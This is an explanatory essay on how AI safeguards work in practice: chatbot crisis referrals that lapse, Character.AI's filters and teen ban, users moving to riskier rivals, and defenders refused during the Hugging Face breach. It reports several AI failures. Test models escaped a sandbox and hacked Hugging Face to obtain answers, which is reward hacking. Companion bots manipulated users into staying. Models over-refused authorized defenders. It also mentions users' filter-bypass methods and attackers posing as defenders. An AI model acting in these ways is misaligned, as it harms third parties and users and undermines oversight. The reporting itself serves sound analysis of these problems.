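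If a chatbot drops a safeguard when users repeat themselves, the safeguard protects only the users who don't. These chatbots would score almost full marks on a test of their first replies, but many stopped referring the user to help after one polite sentence declining it. Users don't need a trick to cause this, and may not even be trying to get around the safeguard. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the safeguard is likely to stop working soonest for those who need it most. A user who finds that a single "no" stops the referrals will probably say it sooner next time.

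A chatbot can keep recommending outside help and still do little else to care for the user. When users declined a referral, the most persistent chatbot asked about their safety in 2% of its replies and offered to keep talking in fewer than 1%. It mostly repeated the referral, which is close to what the interviewed users called abandonment. The least persistent chatbot dropped the referral almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply to a declined referral and recommended outside help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. Ranking the two by referrals alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares more about whether the chatbot keeps checking on the person.

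A chatbot can keep urging a person to seek outside help while continuing to talk with them. One chatbot did so through an average of eight declined referrals, asking about safety and offering to keep talking in about 95% or more of its replies. But almost every chatbot neglected to ask why the person didn't want help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included that question. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed had specific reasons, such as fear of the police, and a chatbot that knew the reason could suggest something else.

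Chatbots that gave up early also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues contrast this with suicide prevention training for teachers and other laypeople, which teaches them to connect a person with help rather than become that help themselves.

In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave in sooner. In two of them, the average time before it gave in fell by about half. Developers may have been responding to complaints about intrusive referrals, but the study can't show why the change happened. The simulated user also never gave a reason or softened, as a real person might. And the researchers used the interface for programmers, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

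### The same refusal again and again

A chatbot can also hold its position so rigidly that the conversation stops making sense. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, call this "refusal looping". In one of their examples, a user justifies stealing from a shop by saying it has insurance, and the chatbot replies that it can't encourage illegal behavior. The user then argues that nobody is getting hurt, and the chatbot repeats its reply word for word. Both refusals are defensible, but the chatbot has ignored the user's second argument.

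Deng and colleagues generated 2,980 conversations between simulated users and five models, GPT-4o and four smaller ones. In half of the conversations, the simulated user grew more emotional over time. GPT-4o had at least one breakdown in 64% of the ordinary conversations and 77% of the emotional ones. Three of the smaller models had breakdowns in more than 90% of both kinds.

We can learn little about looping from these rates, because they also include faults such as hollow sympathy and contradictory advice. The study also can't show that repeated refusals make people angry, because the researchers scripted the anger. Many of the simulated users were excusing bad behavior, and the models are now old. The remedy Deng and colleagues propose still makes sense for someone in distress. They want the chatbot to keep its limit while responding to the person's latest point and offering a next step.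 Therapists do much the same when they repair trust after a call to the police.

### What would count as a good outcome?

A good outcome for someone in a suicidal crisis is that they survive, feel less desperate and reach help they are willing to use, whereas for the man who mentioned his drink it is just that the conversation continues. The tests of chatbots and filters score text, and Tang and colleagues recorded memories and opinions, so none of this research shows whether a refusal or referral left anyone safer.

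Zuromski and colleagues looked for but found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether they sought help or became more or less suicidal. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, the kind of service chatbots refer people to, yet they regard giving out a crisis line's number as the bare minimum. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred these adults to crisis lines, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing.

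A Dutch experiment came closer to measuring what people do, although it involved a website rather than a chatbot. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but didn't expect to contact the helpline. Their method drew on *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, an earlier trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock that tried to increase the use of crisis services among users of Koko, a mental health app. The Dutch researchers asked all the visitors what was holding them back, and the most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. Half the visitors, chosen at random, then read a message that addressed their own reason, and the rest read general advice.

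Among those who finished, 33.1% of the people who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored message did make people say they were somewhat more likely to get in touch later. The result gives reason to doubt that better-worded referrals will change behavior quickly. It doesn't rule out having chatbots ask about barriers, because both groups answered that question and only the reply differed.

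Another approach is to have a person contact the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested this with Sona, a mental health chatbot made by the company they work for. Users were told beforehand that a member of the care team would contact them if their answers raised a safety concern, the kind of warning Tang and colleagues' interviewees had asked for. On average, clinicians began trying to reach people about 11 minutes after an alert. They reached fewer than half of them, 25 of 81 in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second. The study didn't test whether contact reduced the danger.

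The Dutch helpline is anonymous, so its researchers couldn't find out whether people got in touch later. A chatbot has a better chance of finding out, because the same person may come back the next day. One professional Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested that it could ask which of the recommended services the person had called and, if none, encourage them to pause and call one. Developers would then learn whether anyone follows their referrals, although a user who fears a police visit may not answer honestly.

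## Leaving a restricted service: Character.AI

When ChatGPT refused to answer a user's question about a prayer, the user took it to Gemini. Researchers can learn little from one person switching chatbots, but Character.AI offers a larger case. Between 2024 and 2026, the company behind this role-playing service tightened its safeguards several times and finally closed its main feature to everyone under 18. Many users announced that they were leaving. Some ended up somewhere worse, but nobody has counted how many.

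### What people do there

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users create characters by writing a name and an opening message, and by default anyone else can chat with each character. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) cites estimates that the service had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, over half of them aged 24 or younger. The average user spent more than an hour a day there.

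In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,468 character profiles and 2,078 Reddit posts to learn what these people were looking for. The two main uses were romantic or sexual roleplay and storytelling. Of the 1,468 most popular profiles, 63% set up an intimate relationship between the character and the user, 39% used a character from an existing game, show or book, and 22% involved violence or abuse.

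Users like these will often run into restrictions on sex and violence, as the novelist did with her murder scene. The interruption is worse for them than for her because they are taking part in the story.

### Early complaints about the filter

Kieserman and colleagues read Reddit posts from up to about the end of 2024, before the strictest measures. People complained far more often that the characters held back than that they went too far. Posters described replies that stopped halfway through or just as a scene reached its climax. One said the filter now caught cuddling and kissing.

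The filter blocked things that some users considered mild but let through things that upset others. One character proposed marriage after a single compliment, and others turned family scenes sexual. One poster shared a character's description of sexual coercion, with a warning that it might be distressing.

Some users asked on forums how to get past the filter, and others shared methods they had tested or posted results that other users praised. But one user, whose favorite character had become passive and forgetful, got bored after a few messages and went on social media instead. People who respond this way are easy to overlook because they neither fight the restriction nor look for another chatbot.

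The sample is biased because Kieserman and colleagues deliberately collected 830 posts about "addiction" to the service. Two-fifths of their posts therefore come from a search for people who worried about overusing it or were discussing those who did. The study is good evidence of the range of things users say, but not of how common each one is.

In the summer of 2024, users also complained that their characters had become stupid. 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* describes characters that remembered only the last message or two, got stuck in loops and all sounded alike. Several of these users had no interest in erotic roleplay, including one who couldn't get a character from the video game Street Fighter to fight.

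Character.AI told 404 Media that it hadn't made "any major changes", though it was always running tests and some users might have been in one. It also said it would never support pornography. A change to the model seems a more likely cause of the problems than the filter, which users tended to blame, though nobody outside the company could check. A filter that blocks replies wouldn't make a character forget what someone said three messages ago.

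### From a filter to a ban

In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI. Setzer, who was 14, had died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with chatbots on the service. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, on the day the family sued, the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations. Two families in Texas sued in December. That month, Character.AI announced parental controls, reminders about time spent in the app, and a separate model for users under 18 with tighter limits on romantic content.

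On 29 October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025). Until then, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that they would get new ways to make videos and stories with the characters, and that the company would check ages with its own software and outside tools such as Persona. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told CNBC, "we hope this raises the bar for everybody else."

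Unlike a filter, which blocks particular requests, this ban excludes users because of their age. The company no longer has to guess what a teenager's message means, but it turns away a 16-year-old who wants help with a fantasy story along with one who wants a sexual conversation.

In the posts examined in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), people often accepted limits on sexual content for minors but objected that many teenagers used the apps for comfort and creativity. The ban took away a support for those who relied on a character to cope with bad days. Users asked for alternatives and time to adjust, but Character.AI gave them just under four weeks.

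Teenagers could also stay by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the age limits as weakly enforced and reports anecdotes of minors still getting in, although those anecdotes may predate the new checks. Teenagers who pass as adults presumably get the adult version, which has fewer restrictions than the one the company had built for teenagers, so the ban would have removed a safeguard for them.

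### The revolt of 2026

By 2026, adults were protesting too. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* found hundreds of angry posts on the main Character.AI forum and five breakaway forums, with names like CharacterAIRevolution, for people who wanted to fight the changes or find another service. When employees asked for feedback on a new model called PipSqueak 2, they got about 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

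The users had several grievances at once, and only some of them concerned safeguards.

| Complaint | What had changed | A safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | New restrictions on content | Yes |
| Age checks | Verification that users found invasive | Yes |
| Model quality | PipSqueak 2 replaced models that people liked, and one user found it generic and short on dialogue | No, as far as anyone can tell |
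| Usage limits | Free users could chat less | No |
| Advertising | Ads throughout the app | No |

Someone who posts "Anybody else quitting?" could be leaving for any of these reasons. A person who leaves over the ads may well end up on a service with fewer safeguards, even though the safeguards had nothing to do with the decision. Grievances also add up. A filter that users tolerate on a free, lively service may drive them away from one with ads and a dull model, so even a careful exit survey would mislead if it asked for a single reason.

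Older posts show the same mixture. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) classified 3,292 Reddit posts written between 2017 and August 2025 by people in romantic relationships with AI, mostly users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these posts, 31% were mainly about technical problems and 26% were mainly about the platforms' rules. The two categories are hard to separate because people often reported a new restriction on romance as if an update had broken something.

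Protest has worked elsewhere. Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, and *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that the company reversed course after users described the change as a real loss. Character.AI was much less free to do the same because families were suing it over the deaths of children.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer came forward. 爱范儿's Chinese article *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026) cites Reuters figures of about 12 million monthly users and losses of $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney had offered $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property.

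The safeguards alone don't explain Character.AI's troubles. Every message costs money to generate, the lawsuits were expensive, and the company added the safeguards partly because of the lawsuits.

### Taking a character along

Kieserman and colleagues used one category for posts about joining Character.AI or leaving it for another service, and for migration tools that users had made for one another. They don't report where people went, how many left or what the tools did. They warn that heavy restrictions may send users to less regulated platforms, but they didn't measure this.

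One user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) looked for chatbots without filters because Character.AI's was frustrating. Chang and colleagues found that some people quit a particular service but not AI romance, often after failing to reach anyone at the company. They also found that few users considered a company's secrecy a good enough reason to quit. Because 91% of the users in their data posted only once, the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one service to the next.

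Moving is easier for people who think of a companion as separate from the company that runs it. Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) described companions that had "started" on one service and now ran on another, and they kept character descriptions and old conversations so they could rebuild the companions. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved theirs out of ChatGPT in this way, to services including Claude, Gemini and Grok or to models on their own computers. People who leave a restricted service therefore don't always choose an unrestricted one.

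Many Character.AI characters would be simple to copy. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% had a long description and 4% a detailed definition, though the 4% may be too low because creators can hide definitions. Without these, a character is just a name and an opening message, often for someone from a popular game already covered in any model's training data. The way a character talks is harder to move because, as 爱范儿 points out, saved chats preserve its past replies but not how it would reply next.

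Some people were glad they left. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), published before the ban, looked at why teenagers wanted to cut down on Character.AI or quit. The most common reason was a growing sense that it was damaging their lives. Others gradually stopped using it once they had new people to talk to, and some stopped because they found it too censored. The ban might have helped teenagers who were already trying to quit.

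### The developers waiting for them

After the ban, teenagers pleaded for alternatives on Reddit, where people with products to sell read their posts. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay services and interviewed four developers of small ones.

Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Colley put the site's core users at "16 to 25, give or take". In Paris, Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to promote it on. Minh Luong, the London developer of OpenCharacter, attracted its first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers.

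Many of these services checked age with only a tickbox. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a suicide partner. OpenCharacter let users plug in models they chose, including some with their safeguards removed. Luong, who read many of the conversations, found them "quite disturbing" and said that most were romantic or sexual and that the users seemed young. The site didn't collect ages, so its developer didn't know how many users were children.

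Seewa told its users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them and see every photo. The site had tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate". A teenager who left Character.AI because the age check felt invasive could end up revealing secrets to a stranger.

The developers had little reason to be stricter. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania, had raised its minimum age from 13 to 16 but thought that stronger age checks would only drive users away. Anand had hoped that the ban would raise standards for everyone, but it gave these competitors a supply of customers whom Character.AI had turned away.

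The interviews are strong evidence that small developers recruited people leaving Character.AI, since the developers admitted it, but much weaker evidence of how many people they recruited. Seewa had nearly 400 users. Luong claimed 100,000 for OpenCharacter, but even if all of them had come from Character.AI, they would be only 0.5% of its 20 million users.

Larger sites have problems too. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on 1,200 goodbyes to chatbots on six leading companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of cases, the chatbot used some form of emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving.

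### How risky are the rivals?

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson compared Character.AI with 15 competitors. On each platform they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random, and divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each set. The questions came from an existing safety test and covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, illegal activity, toxic language and adult content. The researchers asked each question in a new chat. A program rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as unsafe.

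On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joyland had the highest rate, about 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, just under 39%. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate, making it one of the safer platforms in the group, but it still gave unsafe answers more often than any of the general-purpose models, which all stayed below 25%.

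JanitorAI, a rival with about 103 million visits a month, ranked in the middle, seventh from the bottom. Refusals made up 28% of its safe answers, the highest share of any character platform, while Character.AI's share was under 10%, among the lowest. So a platform can refuse more and still be less safe overall. Character.AI's reputation for strictness comes from people who wanted romance and violence in their stories, and the benchmark mostly tested other things.

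The test is a poor guide to what a teenager who leaves Character.AI would encounter elsewhere. Wei and colleagues didn't count adult answers as unsafe if the platform allowed the character to produce them. That is reasonable for adult users, but it hides which platforms allow adult content, the difference that matters most for a 15-year-old. The test also used single questions, while the lawsuits against Character.AI concern relationships that lasted weeks or months.

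*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) came closer to studying such relationships by having nine simulated users talk to the chatbots in 25 scenarios. On Character.AI, 35.7% of the responses were harmful, often because the chatbot warmly agreed with someone who was planning something dangerous. The simulated users didn't try the small sites, so we can't compare those sites with Character.AI. But the result does mean that staying on Character.AI wasn't enough to keep people safe.

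### Did the ban move the harm or reduce it?

Some people clearly got what they were refused elsewhere, which is called displacement. Whether the ban did more harm than good depends on the total harm and benefit across everyone it affected.

Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each got one harmful reply a day before the ban. Afterwards, 200 lie about their age and keep using the service, 500 stop using such chatbots, and 300 move to a service where they each get two harmful replies a day. The daily total is now 200 + 600 = 800 harmful replies, a fifth fewer than before. If 300 stop and 500 move instead, the total is 200 + 1,000 = 1,200, a fifth more than before. In this example, whether the ban reduces harmful replies depends on how many teenagers quit rather than move to the riskier service.

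More generally, if a share *m* of the excluded users move to a new service, spend *u* times as long there as on the old one, and face *k* times the risk per hour, the harm to them is *m* × *u* × *k* times the harm to all the excluded users before. Any harm to users who stay on the old service under a false age must be added to this. There is some evidence for each quantity, but none of it is good enough to use in the formula.

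| What would have to be known | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many left because of the safeguards | Monthly users fell from over 20 million in October 2024 to about 12 million in October 2026 | Their ages and reasons |
| How many stayed under a false age | Anecdotes | A count of minors who pass the age check |
| How many stopped altogether | Teenagers' posts about quitting | A follow-up of the same people |
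| How many moved, and how much they now use | The small developers' own figures | The share who came from Character.AI, and their hours before and after |
| How much riskier the new services are | Wei and colleagues' benchmark | Long conversations, teenagers' accounts and the smallest sites |

The drop of about eight million users is a net change, not a count of the people who chose to leave. It combines everyone who quit over ads, limits or a worse model with the minors whom the company shut out, minus new users. The timing of the drop is also uncertain, because the study with simulated users, published in May 2026, still gave a figure of 20 million.

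There is just as little evidence about where users went. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), 62.1% of the teenagers' Reddit posts that named a platform mentioned Character.AI, and only 2.6% mentioned JanitorAI, its best-known uncensored rival. These figures hardly suggest a mass move to JanitorAI, but the study doesn't compare posts from before and after the ban, and teenagers who use an adult site have good reason not to say so.

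The benchmark puts a rough limit on *k*. Character.AI scored at least 39% and the worst platform about 80%, so no rival was much more than twice as bad on those questions. If that held for teenagers and they chatted as much as before, the ban would reduce the total unless about half or more of them moved to rivals. But the ratio for teenagers is probably higher, because they used a stricter version of Character.AI than adults did, the count leaves out most sexual content, and the benchmark didn't test sites like Seewa.

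On this evidence, a net reduction looks more likely than not, mainly because many people don't replace a service they lose, but this conclusion is tentative. A survey asking people who used Character.AI as minors in 2025 what they use now, and for how long, would be stronger evidence than more Reddit posts.

### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Researchers had already studied this kind of displacement on social media. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites when Reddit took action against them. The communities were r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resented women over their own lack of sexual relationships.

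In both cases activity fell substantially after Reddit acted, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites than on the old forums. But in one case, r/The_Donald, the people who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization in their writing afterwards.

The fall in activity supports the guess that many Character.AI users stopped using chatbots. Moving takes effort, and people who only half cared about a forum or a chatbot won't bother. The fall may have been smaller among chatbot users, though. A chatbot, unlike a forum, is useful without other users, so Seewa could offer a complete service with 400 users. Members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels also had a single new site to go to, whereas dozens of companies were competing for the people leaving Character.AI.

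The finding about extremism is harder to apply to Character.AI. Members of a political forum can radicalize one another, and they have less to restrain them when moderate members don't follow them to a new site. People on companion sites mostly talk to software, so any new danger comes from the model and the business that runs it. Reddit also acted against communities for their behavior, whereas Character.AI excluded teenagers for being under 18, though most had broken no rule.

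Part of the pattern may still hold, because the people most willing to follow a forum to a new site were probably the most committed, and the teenagers most willing to look for a replacement are probably the most attached to their characters. If so, the invented example is too optimistic, because the 300 who move would be the heaviest users of the original 1,000 and among the most vulnerable. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could check for such a change because the posts on the new sites were public, but only the developers can read the conversations on the companion sites.

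## Refusing the defenders: security teams and the Hugging Face breach

Unlike Character.AI, which restricted its service to protect its users, AI companies restrict help with hacking to protect everyone else. This can hinder people who defend computer systems. They may need to paste in malicious code and ask what it does, or ask whether a known weakness would let an intruder in, but an attacker could send the same messages. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) draws a parallel with medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison.

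In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, tried to use leading US models to analyze a breach of its systems, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company did the analysis with GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI.

### The break-in

The intruder was an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model the agent ran on.

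Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it applies to public models. The test environment wasn't supposed to give them direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the environment's software and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

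According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that training may have encouraged this. During one training run, agents increasingly exploited weaknesses in their environment when their tools failed, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

OpenAI took a while to realize what its models had done. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

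### What the safeguards blocked

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agent. It wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, which meant sending a model many real attack commands and a lot of malicious code. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards, Hugging Face said, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze the log, and the model helped work out which credentials the agent had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

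Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused its requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and Fortune also reported that they were Anthropic's. So Anthropic's safeguards obstructed the investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's models, which had been able to attack because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards.

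It's less clear whether the refusals slowed Hugging Face's response. Cisco's security research group, Talos, wrote in August that having to switch models delayed it. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its own account, but it does mention the benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. A security team might prefer a private model for that reason even if the hosted ones never refused.

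Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises against assuming that incident response tools will work on real attack material.

### Refusals at a student competition

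The break-in shows that safeguards can block defenders, but not how often they do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a larger sample of 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024. Since every request came from a defender in an authorized contest, the researchers count every refusal as an error.

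The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

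Hugging Face was trying to analyze logs, a task the models never refused. Its requests were probably blocked because its logs were full of live attack commands, whereas ordinary logs contain little that resembles an attack. Hugging Face was also dealing with the safeguards of 2026, including any separate filters. The name of a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a safeguard will block it.

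The 12.2% includes flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague guidance that avoided usable detail. Campbell and colleagues identified these with a program that searched the replies for typical phrases. The study included no attackers, so a model that answered everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore measure how often models refuse defenders, but not how often they help attackers.

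The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms like "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, which is doubtful. Their percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a term, and they compared these with everything else the students asked. The models may have refused some of the 120 because of what the students asked for, regardless of wording.

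The same arithmetic implies that about seven in eight refused requests contained none of the listed terms, so a simple list of banned words couldn't explain those refusals. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a program that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.83. One that used only the presence of attack terms or a mention of authorization scored 0.57. A defender who replaces "exploit" with a milder word may therefore still be refused, like the novelist who replaces "stabbed" with "attacked".

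People can rephrase a request that an AI system refuses, but an autonomous agent defending a network may have no way to do so. Campbell and colleagues worry that such an agent could fail silently and report the job as done, leaving the system exposed.

### Telling the model you have permission

Explaining that the work was authorized, a natural response to a refusal, didn't help defenders in the competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization (for instance, by saying that the student was on the "blue team", the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests. They refused 50% of requests that combined such a claim with an attack term, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

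Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would produce the same gap. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claim and tried again, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence but not conclusive, because the researchers describe rewriting the refused requests, and some of those would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. Claiming authorization probably didn't help these students and may have hurt them.

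Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. A claim of authorization may signal that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people often make such claims when jailbreaking. In a Reuters report on the Hugging Face breach, Soni and Singh note that attackers in recent AI-enabled break-ins had indeed tricked models by presenting their work as defensive.

A claim of authorization is weak evidence by itself. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 1,000 security requests, 980 from defenders and 20 from attackers, so 2% are malicious. If 60% of each group claims to be authorized, the developer gets 600 claims, 588 from defenders and 12 from attackers, and 2% are still malicious. The claim doesn't help the developer tell the groups apart because attackers are as likely as defenders to make it.

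If attackers claim authorization more often than defenders do, the claim is a warning sign. If 90% of attackers and 60% of defenders make it, 18 of the 606 claims come from attackers, or about 3%. A model that treats volunteered credentials as a warning sign could therefore be right on average, even though it is wrong about every student in the competition.

Now suppose the developer checks people's identities and employers. The checks let through 588 of the defenders, the same 60%, but only one of the attackers. One in 589 is about 0.17%, roughly a twelfth of the original share. The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of attackers for each defender:

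odds after the check = odds before × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of defenders who pass)

The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. For a typed claim, which attackers can make as easily as defenders can, the fraction in brackets is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so the odds stay the same. For the identity checks, the fraction is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or one-twelfth, which makes the odds 1 to 588. Evidence of purpose is useful only if attackers find it harder to produce than defenders do.

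The checks have drawbacks that the 0.17% doesn't measure. The other 392 defenders either failed the checks or never applied, and still face the ordinary safeguards. The attacker who passed now has a model that refuses much less, and could do more damage with it than the other 19 could with the restricted version.

### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI responded to the breach by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which relaxes safeguards for vetted defenders, and by helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defenses. The program had started earlier in 2026. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was expanding the program, while Anthropic was limiting its most capable model, Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, to about 40 organizations.

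Three weeks after the announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledged that the filters on its public models can block legitimate defensive work. The company now offered two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removed those filters for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less.

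OpenAI tested the levels on advanced requests, such as combining several weaknesses into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. But these requests were close to real attacks, so the test doesn't show how Blue performs on the defensive work it is meant for.

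By the end of November 2026, only customers with Red could get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions. An independent researcher could get fewer refusals on some older models after verifying their identity and setting up the hardware security keys that OpenAI requires of individuals. Neither Blue nor Red allows customers to build the less restricted models into products for other people.

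### Anthropic's verified access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses | Organizations only | Two weeks, but longer at present |
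| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a selfie. The evidence required for Red Team Access favors established firms. A security testing company can qualify with any one of several credentials, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the access for clients, so a business that outsources its defense depends on its contractor to apply.

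According to an earlier version of the page, Anthropic may turn down organizations whose main work isn't defensive security or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether local laws could force an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A hospital's security team could therefore be turned down because of the country it works in, even if it has done nothing wrong.

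Approved customers can still be refused. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block work that a customer's level allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of a model's work without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the scan for an attack. Like OpenAI's safe-completions, this limits the output instead of judging the user. A code scanner wouldn't have read Hugging Face's log, but Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, including ones for incident response.

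### Would verification have helped Hugging Face?

A verified account might have helped if Hugging Face had already had one. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, which the technology reseller WWT published in the month of the breach, advised every company that defends software to get a verified account "before the next incident, not during it". Some applicants reported getting approval within a business day, but even that is slow in an emergency, since the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted only about four days.

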